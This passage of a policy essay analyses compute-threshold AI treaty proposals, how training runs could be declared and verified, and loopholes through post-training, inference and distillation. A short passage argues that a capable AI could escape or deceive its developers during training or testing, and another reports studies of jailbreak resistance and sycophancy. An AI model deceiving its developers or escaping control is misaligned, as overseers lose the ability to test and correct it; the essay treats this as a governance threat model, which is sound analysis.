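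Without these rules, an owner could write off working chips as scrap. But the rules would also create a lot of routine work. If 5 per cent of the chips in a data centre with 100,000 failed each year, the operator would have to document about 14 dead chips a day and get approval for deliveries of replacements. The draft's transfer rule applies to any number of chips, so the treaty body would probably have to approve deliveries in batches.

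### Other proposals and existing law

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would require developers to have a licence and get approval before training. Both plans also include a registry of chip locations and reports on compute use. *A Narrow Path* adds identity checks on customers who rent compute, and *Keep the Future Human* adds cryptographic proof of what a training run did. Their training licences start at 10²⁵ FLOP, so far fewer developers would have to file paperwork than under the MIRI draft.

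Al Ramiah and colleagues propose "offline licensing", in which each chip may perform a set number of FLOP and then stops, or slows severely, until an authority renews its licence. The authority could refuse if the chip had moved to a prohibited country or belonged to a barred user. The operator can load a new licence from a disk, so the chip needs no internet connection. A licence for 10²¹ FLOP would last an H100 about 29 days at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation. Because the limit covers all of a chip's arithmetic, refusing a renewal would also cut off a hospital or a chatbot service running an approved model on it.

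Chipmakers would have to report their chips' production, specifications and sales, and later owners would have to report where the chips went and what they were for. Cloud companies would have to establish who their large customers were and what they wanted the compute for.

All of these are proposals, but the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are already law, although the New York act doesn't take effect until January 2027. Under the EU act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Ansari notes that developers of such models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The two American acts apply above 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of their requirements cover only large companies.

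| Instrument | Status | What someone must file | Approval before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Proposal | Code, data and FLOP estimate for each run above 10²² FLOP; chip register | Yes, from American and Chinese inspectors |
| *A Narrow Path* | Proposal | Licence applications, chip locations, compute use | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Proposal | Licence applications, chip locations, compute use, proof of training | Yes |
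| Compute Pause Button | Proposal | Chip production, sales, ownership and use; identity of large cloud customers | Only when a chip's compute budget runs out |
| EU AI Act | Law | Notice of passing 10²⁵ FLOP; serious incidents; technical documents on request | No |
| SB 53 | Law | Published safety framework and model reports; safety incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | No |
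| RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Published safety framework; safety incidents within 72 hours | No |

The laws mostly require developers to describe their models and precautions, and developers don't need permission to train. The MIRI draft would require the code and data themselves, before the model exists. Scher and colleagues sketch a staged route, which they call hypothetical, that starts with lighter requirements. In its second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centres but not algorithms or model parameters. They would also notify each other before major training runs. These duties are much closer to existing law than those in the final agreement.

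### A sample declaration

The hospital group from the earlier example wants to train a scan-reading model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. It rents 64 H100s in a declared data centre. The draft has no reporting form, so the table shows what a complete report might look like and why it would include each item.

| Item | Entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafting reports on X-rays and CT scans | The treaty body may ask for it |
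| Estimated compute | 5 × 10²² FLOP at 16-bit precision | Required |
| Size of model and data | 10 billion parameters; 830 billion tokens, counting repeats | Supports the estimate |
| Hardware and time | 64 H100s for 23 days at 40 per cent utilisation | Supports the estimate |
| Training code | The complete program | Required |
| Training data | All scans and doctors' reports, under supervised access | Required |
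| Techniques | Model design, training algorithm and data preparation | Inspectors compare them with the whitelist |
| Possible changes | Smaller training steps if the run becomes unstable | Needs advance approval |
| Starting point | Random parameters, no earlier model | Shows that the run is not post-training |

The model and data sizes imply about 5 × 10²² FLOP, as do the hardware figures. If the group had asked for 640 chips for 23 days, the model and data would have accounted for only a tenth of the chips' capacity.

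The group's government would send the report to the treaty body, whose staff would read the code and examine the data under supervision. The two inspectors would need to see enough to check the techniques. The treaty body would also share information about the run with the American and Chinese governments, even if the hospitals were in Brazil. Other member states would have no general right to see this information.

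If the training algorithm were not on the whitelist, the group would have to use an older one or wait for the treaty body to add it. The treaty body could allow the run but reject one of the planned changes, or refuse the whole plan if privacy law kept its staff from seeing the scans. Without a presumption of approval for medical models, the American or Chinese inspector could also withhold approval for any reason, since the draft doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. Brazil could take the dispute to the Executive Council, but the Council acts by consensus, so the country whose inspector had refused could block a reversal.

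None of the compute-based filing duties in the three laws would apply to this run. It is 200 times smaller than the EU's threshold and 2,000 times smaller than the American ones.

### Telling training from other work

A declaration shows only what the operator says the chips will do. The 64 H100s in the example could train a different model, serve users of an existing one or simulate the climate, and an observer couldn't tell which by looking at them. Scher and colleagues therefore require continuous verification at covered clusters. Possible methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, declarations of the jobs the chips perform, and reruns of those jobs.

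Power use is the easiest of these to measure. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average, and power use stays at such a level for weeks during a large run. But Ansari points out that climate models, molecular simulations and financial modelling can also use a lot of power. He found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms.

Software can do better by combining several signals, such as power, network traffic, memory use and processor load. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. That is accurate enough to guide inspectors but not to prove a violation. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and the classifier errs 5 per cent of the time in each direction. It would catch 95 of the training jobs but also flag 495 others, so more than four-fifths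 of the alarms would be false. The tests also involved cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically measured accuracy against an operator who is trying to disguise training.

Another approach is to make prohibited work impractical. Chips training a model together usually have to exchange corrections to its parameters constantly, while a small group of chips can serve users with little communication with the rest. The MIRI draft therefore lets the treaty body limit the speed of the links between chips. The treaty body can also restrict numerical precision to separate AI from other work, because many scientific simulations need more precise numbers than AI does. The limit on link speed is becoming less effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training produced comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

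Reruns give stronger evidence about a particular job. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves the model's parameters at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks some intervals, repeats the training and compares the results. If the hospital group saved a checkpoint every hour, its run would have about 550 intervals, and repeating 11 of them would take 2 per cent of the original compute. A match is good evidence that the developer did the declared work in those hours, but it does not rule out other work on the same chips.

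For that, the inspector needs an account of all the chips' time. If the operator could explain only 20 of the 23 days, the chips could have done about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP of unknown work in the other three. Scher and colleagues ask for verification of "total chip usage" and put the burden of proof on the operator. If the treaty body cannot get sufficient assurance, the chips must be switched off and stay off under observation. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort when they judge such a regime technically sufficient for declared facilities. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, the case in which switching off a data centre would be hardest.

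Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to detect the training of a new model than dangerous use of an old one. They accept that dangerous use is harder to detect because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. This reason becomes weaker as models can do more AI research by themselves. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from use, because the model spends much of the training run producing outputs, as it does when serving users.

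At sensitive sites such as military and intelligence data centres, the draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This makes the agreement easier for governments to accept, but the draft acknowledges that other members may find it unfair. It would also weaken the evidence about some of the places where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

### Which checks exist today

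Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-step scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has at least a working prototype. A "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear path to being built. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because they have easier and harder versions.

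| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspection; coarse power monitoring; cloud companies' records and control of access; classifying jobs when operators cooperate; analysis of trade data; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Classifying jobs when operators may cheat; customer identity checks; chip registries; locating chips with software; limits on networks within a data centre |
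| Requires R&D | Counting FLOP on the chip; proof of training; secure processors that vouch for a chip's work; hardware off-switches; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Network limits built into chips; runs that cannot start without several governments' cryptographic keys |

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published literature, without input from an expert panel, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. Still, they indicate which declarations an agreement could check early on. A state could compile the chip register now, and inspectors could visit the sites and count the chips. Between visits, software could help locate chips by timing how long they take to answer signals from several dozen computers in known locations. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up this system and running it for several years would cost less than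 $1 million.

The FLOP estimate for a training run is harder to confirm, because on-chip counting and proof of training both still need research. Ansari concludes that a multilateral treaty depends most on the least mature mechanisms. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by stationing inspectors at the chips from the start and replacing some of them with technology later. This is more practical than waiting for new hardware, but it requires many skilled inspectors whom both governments trust.

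Al Ramiah and colleagues are more optimistic about licences on chips. They cite an estimate that a version in firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. This does not contradict Ansari, whose rating is for licences enforced by the hardware itself. The firmware version might suit cooperative companies but would offer little assurance about a hostile state.

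### Secrets and sealed declarations

These declarations can reveal training code that embodies years of research and training data that includes patient records or classified files. A register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues require the treaty body to protect secrets, and they point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks. But their draft also requires the treaty body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, and says it may "not filter or withhold information" from them. Secrets declared by a company in either country would therefore go to the rival government, which is the rival most likely to exploit them.

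The text is inconsistent about access to models. Under one article, states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Under others, the treaty body can demand checkpoints, which are usable copies of a model, and must share what it receives. Negotiators would have to settle which rule prevails.

Some technical methods could reduce the exposure. The H100 already contains a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the chip's owner cannot read. In principle, it could certify that a run stayed under a limit without revealing the code. But Ansari reports that current versions do not support jobs spread over many chips, so they would not work for the hospital group's 64. He also describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for the two sides to run their checks on a neutral cluster that both trust. The developer's files would never have to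 enter a rival's computers, but both sides would first have to be satisfied that the cluster had not been compromised.

Cryptographic escrow would let a state commit to a full declaration while revealing it only piece by piece. It relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. The state would compute a hash for each entry in its register and hand over only the hashes. When inspectors chose an entry, the state would reveal it, and they would recompute the hash to confirm that the entry had not changed. The state would also need to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, since a rival could otherwise guess likely entries and check whether their hashes matched.

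Suppose a state declares 200 clusters in this way and has falsified 20 of the entries. If inspectors open ten entries at random and visit the sites, they have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false entry. The other 190 locations remain secret, and the state cannot rewrite those entries after seeing which sites the inspectors chose. However, escrow proves only that the declaration is unchanged, so it cannot reveal a cluster that the state left out.

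The MIRI draft has no provision for escrow, and using escrow for the register would mean giving up the rule that the United States and China see everything. Escrow would be less useful for training runs, because inspectors have to read the hospital group's code before they can approve it. The group could seal its checkpoints and logs for later spot checks, but not its code.

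## The case for treating training compute as a measure of risk

All of these duties depend on a FLOP total, which makes sense only if the total indicates how dangerous a training run is likely to be. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. More training compute produces a more capable model.
2. A model with more general capability could do more severe harm.
3. Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, and outsiders can check it.
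4. No other measure does all of this as well.

If these premises hold, a treaty body that has to sort training runs before they begin should sort them by compute. Where each tier should start and what duties it should impose are separate questions.

### Scaling laws

The first premise rests mainly on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of training runs of different sizes. They predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, averaged over a large amount of text. For a single token, it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth.

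Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of the law:

L(C) = c / C^γ + h

L is the loss and C is the training compute. Researchers estimate the other three numbers from data. The number h is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, at a rate that depends on γ. The MIRI draft's strict threshold is 100 times its monitored threshold. If γ is 0.05, that increase in compute divides the removable part of the loss by 100^0.05, or about 1.26, which cuts it by about a fifth. Another hundredfold increase would cut what remained of that part by another fifth.

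Hendrycks and colleagues write that scaling laws have held across fifteen orders of magnitude of compute. This is strong evidence that larger runs produce better models when the methods stay the same. But the curve is smooth, so the formula provides no basis for setting a limit at any particular point. MIRI points out that the laws also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving quickly.

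### From loss to abilities

A low loss signals danger only through its connection to what the model can do, and Heim and Koessler (2024) report in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this connection is uneven. Models with a lower loss usually do better on tests of ability, but on some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them up further. On other tasks, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

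Some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a mathematics problem has ten steps and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets 80 per cent of steps right will solve about 11 per cent of such problems, and one that gets 95 per cent right will solve about 60 per cent. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score. Such a jump can still matter in practice, because a cyberattack that fails at one step may fail altogether.

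Ruan and colleagues found that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly follow a smooth curve, which they could predict from smaller models. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a series of actions, using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5. But they based that prediction on GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, not on its training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Those scores exist only once someone has trained the model, so inspectors can't use this method to predict what a proposed run will produce.

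### The correlation above 95 per cent

Hendrycks and colleagues quantify the first premise, reporting a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and performance on standard benchmarks. They cite two studies from 2024, both of which support a narrower version of the claim.

The first study, *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues including Hendrycks, examined whether supposed safety benchmarks really measure general ability. It combined each model's results on twelve ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a single capability score. It listed 27 base models, meaning models without post-training, and found a Spearman correlation of 96.5 per cent between the capability score and training compute. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so 100 per cent would mean that the models came in the same order by compute as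 by capability. It doesn't measure how much capability a given increase in compute adds.

The other study, by Ruan and colleagues, covers 77 base models in 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer makes in much the same way, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. Within each family they could compare, the logarithm of training compute explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in general capability, which is equivalent to a correlation above about 0.95. But a family often has only three to five models, and it is easier to fit a line closely to so few points.

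Between families, Ruan and colleagues found large differences in how efficiently developers turn compute into capability. They describe the relationship as:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds one point in two families, but the second scores half a point higher at the same compute. The second family then needs about a third as much compute to reach a given score. A developer using its methods could match a 10²⁴ FLOP model from the first family with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's strict threshold.

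This is compatible with the high correlation across all of Ren and colleagues' models. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, so their training compute probably varied by a factor of hundreds or more, and a threefold difference in efficiency would seldom change their order. The same difference makes compute a poor way to rank runs of similar size, so if two runs were close to a treaty threshold, the one in the stricter tier could easily produce the weaker model.

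Most of the evidence in both studies comes from open models released by mid-2024. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of their main analysis because their tests needed data that the developers do not provide. The analysis is also hard to repeat on the largest recent models, which matter most to a treaty, because their developers publish little about training compute. MIRI cites 2025 work by Pimpale and colleagues as another example of a close correlation between FLOP and benchmark results, but warns that matching benchmarks to real-world abilities is notoriously difficult.

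### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons for the second premise. Many abilities can be used for both good and harm, so a model that is better at finding software flaws can help an attacker as well as a defender. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, which makes the consequences more serious when the models fail.

Ren and colleagues provide some direct evidence about misuse. They tested models on questions about biological, chemical and computer security, as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or carrying out attacks. Chat models trained with more compute tended to score higher, with correlations of 91 per cent for biology, 83 for chemistry and 86 for computer security. These tests measure only a model's knowledge, which is part of what an attacker would need.

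The same study found a much weaker relationship between compute and how models behave. The correlation was between −9 and −23 per cent for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and −32 per cent for a test of harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games. The exception was sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's own opinion, which clearly got worse with more compute. A FLOP total is therefore a better guide to a model's capabilities than to whether it will use them.

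A treaty that kept AI capability low would prevent AI from escaping human control even if nobody could predict its behaviour, because an AI has to be very capable to escape. The premise that greater capability brings greater risk is weaker for more ordinary harms. Heim and Koessler note that greater capability can also reduce risk by making models more accurate and robust, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. They add that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse AI, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope. For problems such as bias in hiring, they recommend rules on how companies use AI, without a compute threshold.

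### Estimating compute in advance

The third premise has good support as long as developers cooperate. Heim and Koessler point out that developers have a strong commercial reason to calculate a run's compute in advance, because renting the chips is expensive. They estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million. A regulator that has the developer's compute estimate can require precautions before training begins, such as better protection against theft of the model. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

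*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists two related advantages of regulating compute: large amounts of it are detectable, and governments can prevent people from using it. Data and algorithms are easier to copy and hide. But a cloud company's assurances are less reliable when a state is concealing its own project.

Regulators also have to choose when a developer's estimate triggers a duty. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest that developers notify the European Commission when they commit resources to the first large training run. By then a developer has a fairly firm plan but hasn't yet produced a model. The study is by outside experts, and the Commission has not necessarily adopted its position.

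Another advantage, according to Heim and Koessler, is that a high threshold spares universities and small companies, because large amounts of compute are expensive. The MIRI draft largely lacks this advantage. MIRI estimates that a run at the strict threshold would cost around a million dollars, so one at the monitored threshold would cost about $10,000, which many research groups could afford.

The fourth premise needs qualifying, because compute is the best measure of risk available before training but not the best overall. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that testing a model's capabilities, or fully estimating its risks, would track danger better than compute does. They prefer compute for the first decision because it is cheap to measure, available early and hard to manipulate. A developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker, but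 it can't cut training compute without losing capability unless it improves its training methods.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. If each correlation were 90 per cent and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 73 per cent.

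They therefore recommend compute thresholds as an "initial filter". A run above the threshold draws the regulator's attention, and the developer has to study its risks. Tests of the finished model then determine which restrictions it needs. Similarly, European law requires a platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks it creates, but doesn't treat its size as proof of harm. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory that exceeds the 30-tonne threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals has to be declared but can keep producing.

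Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want a mechanism for updating it. Erben and colleagues also focus on notification and recommend regular reviews. But Lennart Heim co-wrote all three studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

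The case for using compute as a filter depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose 100 planned runs exceed a threshold and two of them would produce dangerous models. If developers only have to declare their runs, they file 98 reports that turn out to be unnecessary. If the treaty prohibits the runs, the world loses 98 harmless models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds by arguing that a duty to register is a small burden on a company caught by mistake, whereas restrictions on how developers may release models require a careful comparison of benefits and drawbacks. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves.

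This reasoning supports a declaration tier much more strongly than a prohibition tier. Licensing falls in between, because the authority can consider other evidence about a run before refusing it. A prohibition bans a run based on its FLOP total alone, unless the developer obtains an exemption.

Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter requirements should generally have higher thresholds. The MIRI draft's own tiers follow this rule, since its prohibition starts at a hundred times the compute that triggers a report. But that is a tenth of the compute at which a developer must notify the European Commission. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* fit the rule better, because their prohibitions start at a hundred times the EU threshold.

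Heim and Koessler allow some precautions to depend on compute alone, as long as regulators can remove them if they prove unnecessary. A ban on training fits this condition poorly, because the best evidence that a particular run would be harmless would come from testing the model, which the ban prevents anyone from training.

### The danger of testing too late

MIRI responds that the second stage of the filter may come too late, because developers can only determine a model's capabilities after training it, and a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once it exists. A FLOP limit can take effect before anyone builds one. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

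The case for treating training compute as a measure of risk is stronger for loss of control than for misuse. Developers can also limit misuse after training, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But if a system could escape or deceive its developers during training or testing, a rule that relied on those tests would fail to prevent loss of control.

A ban on these grounds requires only that smaller training runs be less likely to cause catastrophe, even if compute is an imprecise measure of risk. The claim that smaller runs are safer is also the part of the argument with the best evidence. But it doesn't determine where to set the limit, since it is as compatible with 10²⁷ FLOP as with 10²⁴. MIRI describes its threshold as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement.

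A treaty could also let developers scale up in small steps, with each model tested before a run a few times larger is allowed. Ruan and colleagues' success in predicting larger models from smaller ones gives this some support, as long as developers keep using similar methods. Small steps would reduce the chance of a large surprise, but they would not remove MIRI's worry, because the last safe step might look just like the ones before it.

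### Hooker's objection

The computer scientist Sara Hooker rejects much of the case for compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that policymakers overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale. Ansari quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One reason he reports is that a developer can make a finished model more capable by using more compute to generate its answers, which a training threshold does not count.

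Hooker wrote the essay as head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on the essay, is more moderate. It recommends supplementing or replacing compute with other measures, letting thresholds change over time, and setting clearer rules for counting FLOP. It also warns that work on thresholds could divert attention from harms that AI is already causing.

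Heim and Koessler agree with some of this, and cite Hooker when they call compute a crude proxy. But they argue that she misjudges what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them, which mainly require reports, tests and security measures. If a threshold is only used to decide which models deserve a closer look, an uncertain relationship between compute and risk is tolerable.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, gives a more empirical reply. It accepts that small models sometimes outperform larger ones, but points out that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in the largest training runs. This supports monitoring whichever runs are largest at the time more than it supports a fixed compute threshold.

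Hooker's claim that the relationship between compute and risk is changing has proved harder to answer. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual. Within a year, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that the compute used to run models could threaten the whole approach, though it noted that models may not be able to make good use of very large amounts.

Some replies defend a threshold as a filter for deciding which models need further review. They do not help the drafters of a prohibition, because a prohibition does not trigger a review. The drafters have to rely on MIRI's argument that testing may come too late. Hooker's point about uncertainty does not refute that argument, since MIRI starts from the same uncertainty, but it does make it harder to defend 10²⁴ FLOP, or any other figure, as the point where the danger begins.

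## Capability that training-compute tiers fail to count

A FLOP limit on training works best if a model's capability comes mainly from one large training run. But developers can also increase capability by post-training a finished model, letting it work longer on each question, copying abilities from a larger model, or training on specialised data. Two OpenAI models show that such methods can make a model trained with less compute more capable than one trained with more.

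### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Neither model's training compute is public, but according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, even though it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch AI attributes the difference to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training, the first large run, as on post-training. They then learned to use reinforcement learning to make "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer can now reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match what previously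 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The total falls about ninefold, so a compute threshold between the two totals would put equally capable models in different tiers.

The treaty drafts would probably avoid this mistake with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 because their tiers are wide. An estimate in the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies that GPT-4.5 took 3 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would have required a licence for it, and for GPT-5 too if that model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The MIRI draft would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and almost certainly GPT-5. But the 10²⁶ threshold in the two American state laws could fall between the two models' training compute, and then only GPT-4.5, the weaker model, would face the stricter rules.

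Models can also improve under a compute cap. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had kept scaling up as it did in earlier generations. OpenAI made a better model without reaching that figure, which is the strict threshold in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

Epoch AI regards the reversal as temporary. Post-training compute started so small that developers could increase it quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months, but they cannot keep up that pace for long. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next generation of models to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Ranking the leading models by training compute may then match their order of capability again, provided their developers use similar methods.

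### Post-training

Post-training can add a lot of capability because the model already has the relevant knowledge from pre-training, and reinforcement learning teaches it to use that knowledge more reliably. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone.

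*Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a small experiment with reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. When answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens, training raised accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, by 41.3 percentage points. At a limit of 64,000 tokens, the trained model scored 22.3 points below the original, because the original used the extra tokens to keep working while the trained model had learned to finish early. Part of the gain at the lower limit therefore came from learning to use fewer tokens rather than from new ability, and an inspector who tested both models at only one limit could badly misjudge the effect of the training.

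To address this, the MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed and that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. Under those assumptions, a run of 10²³ FLOP takes 140,000 to 560,000 hours of H100 time and costs between $210,000 and $1.7 million.

The draft's limit on post-training is generous by the standards of published research. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares training methods in runs of 16,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. At an H100's speed, each run would use between 3 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, which is around the draft's monitored threshold and far below the post-training limit.

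The limit is tight for leading companies. The $2 million of post-training in Epoch AI's illustration would buy 1.2 × 10²³ to 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and even the low estimate exceeds the limit. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog and so a weak source, reports that the software firm Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. But the limit is also weak, because a single approved run of 10²³ FLOP would provide between a tenth and five-sixths of the compute that $2 million buys, so a developer with an older model could still make it considerably more capable.

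Scher and colleagues say they intend the limit for models that predate the agreement, since nobody can recall models whose parameters are already public. But Article IV applies it to every post-training run, so a developer who wanted to use equal compute for pre-training and post-training a new model would have to stop at 10²³ FLOP for each. This may constrain developers more over time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes, from experiments that include very small models, that reinforcement learning should get a larger share of compute as total budgets grow. Developers also use post-training to make models safer, so they would need an exemption for any safety run above the limit.

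### Letting a model work longer

A finished model can often do more when its user uses more compute for inference, which training thresholds don't count. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. In the Qwen experiment, the original model overtook the trained one by using more tokens.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How well does RL scale* that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from making these longer chains productive, and that performance at a fixed length improves much less. If he is right, training compute leaves out much of what makes recent models better. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, accepts that harder tasks take more steps and so cost more to run. But it points out that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast, so high running costs would restrict access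 to a dangerous ability only temporarily.

Adding inference to the FLOP count would not solve the problem. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter in use. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so a 64,000-token answer takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A user could generate two million of these answers before reaching 10²² FLOP. One person's dangerous project could therefore stay far below that total, while ordinary use of a popular chatbot would exceed it.

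Some drafts limit the speed of computing instead. *A Narrow Path* would cap clusters at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s regardless of what they run, and *Keep the Future Human* would cap a single AI system at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. These limits are loose for current models. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a model that uses as much compute per token as DeepSeek-R1 could in theory produce more than a billion tokens a second. The chip licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would count inference along with all other computation on a chip. Miotti's 2023 treaty restricts who may use a system, but not how long a permitted system may run.

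The MIRI draft has no general limit on inference. The treaty body can restrict chip speeds and the links between chips, but only to verify that nobody is training a prohibited model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an innovation making much better use of inference or fine-tuning would pose "a major risk" to the agreement, perhaps with little warning, and they see early signs of a shift in OpenAI's reasoning models.

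The drafters' remedy is to restrict research. According to the notes to Article VIII, a ban on algorithmic progress would have to include better inference methods. Yet the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. So it is unclear whether finding a much better way to organise a model's reasoning would count as restricted research. Closing this gap would mean supervising how people use existing models, which the drafters want to avoid.

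### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". It can take a great deal of compute to train a teacher to write worked solutions, which the student can then learn from. Ansari reports an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos, who point out that a company could train a teacher above a compute threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below the threshold. This scenario is hypothetical and does not measure how much ability the student would gain.

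Suppose a developer has DeepSeek-R1 write 10 billion tokens of solutions and uses them to train an existing model with 7 billion parameters. There are at least three ways to count the compute:

| What counts | FLOP | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student on the solutions | 4 × 10²⁰ | Free |
| Also the teacher's work in writing them | 1.2 × 10²¹ | Free |
| Also the teacher's own training | 4 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

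Sixteen H100s could do the first two steps in about a day, on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which most naturally means the first row, or perhaps the second. Epoch AI raises but does not answer the same question of what counts as training compute for GPT-5, since OpenAI could have used a larger model to write some of GPT-5's training data.

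Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would close the loophole, but it would also make a hobbyist responsible for 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after a day's work on a few chips. Inspectors would also have difficulty enforcing the rule, because they may not be able to tell from a file of solutions which model wrote them. The MIRI draft addresses the problem indirectly by stopping anyone from training a larger teacher, which limits what future students can learn, although existing teachers remain available to everyone.

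### Specialised models

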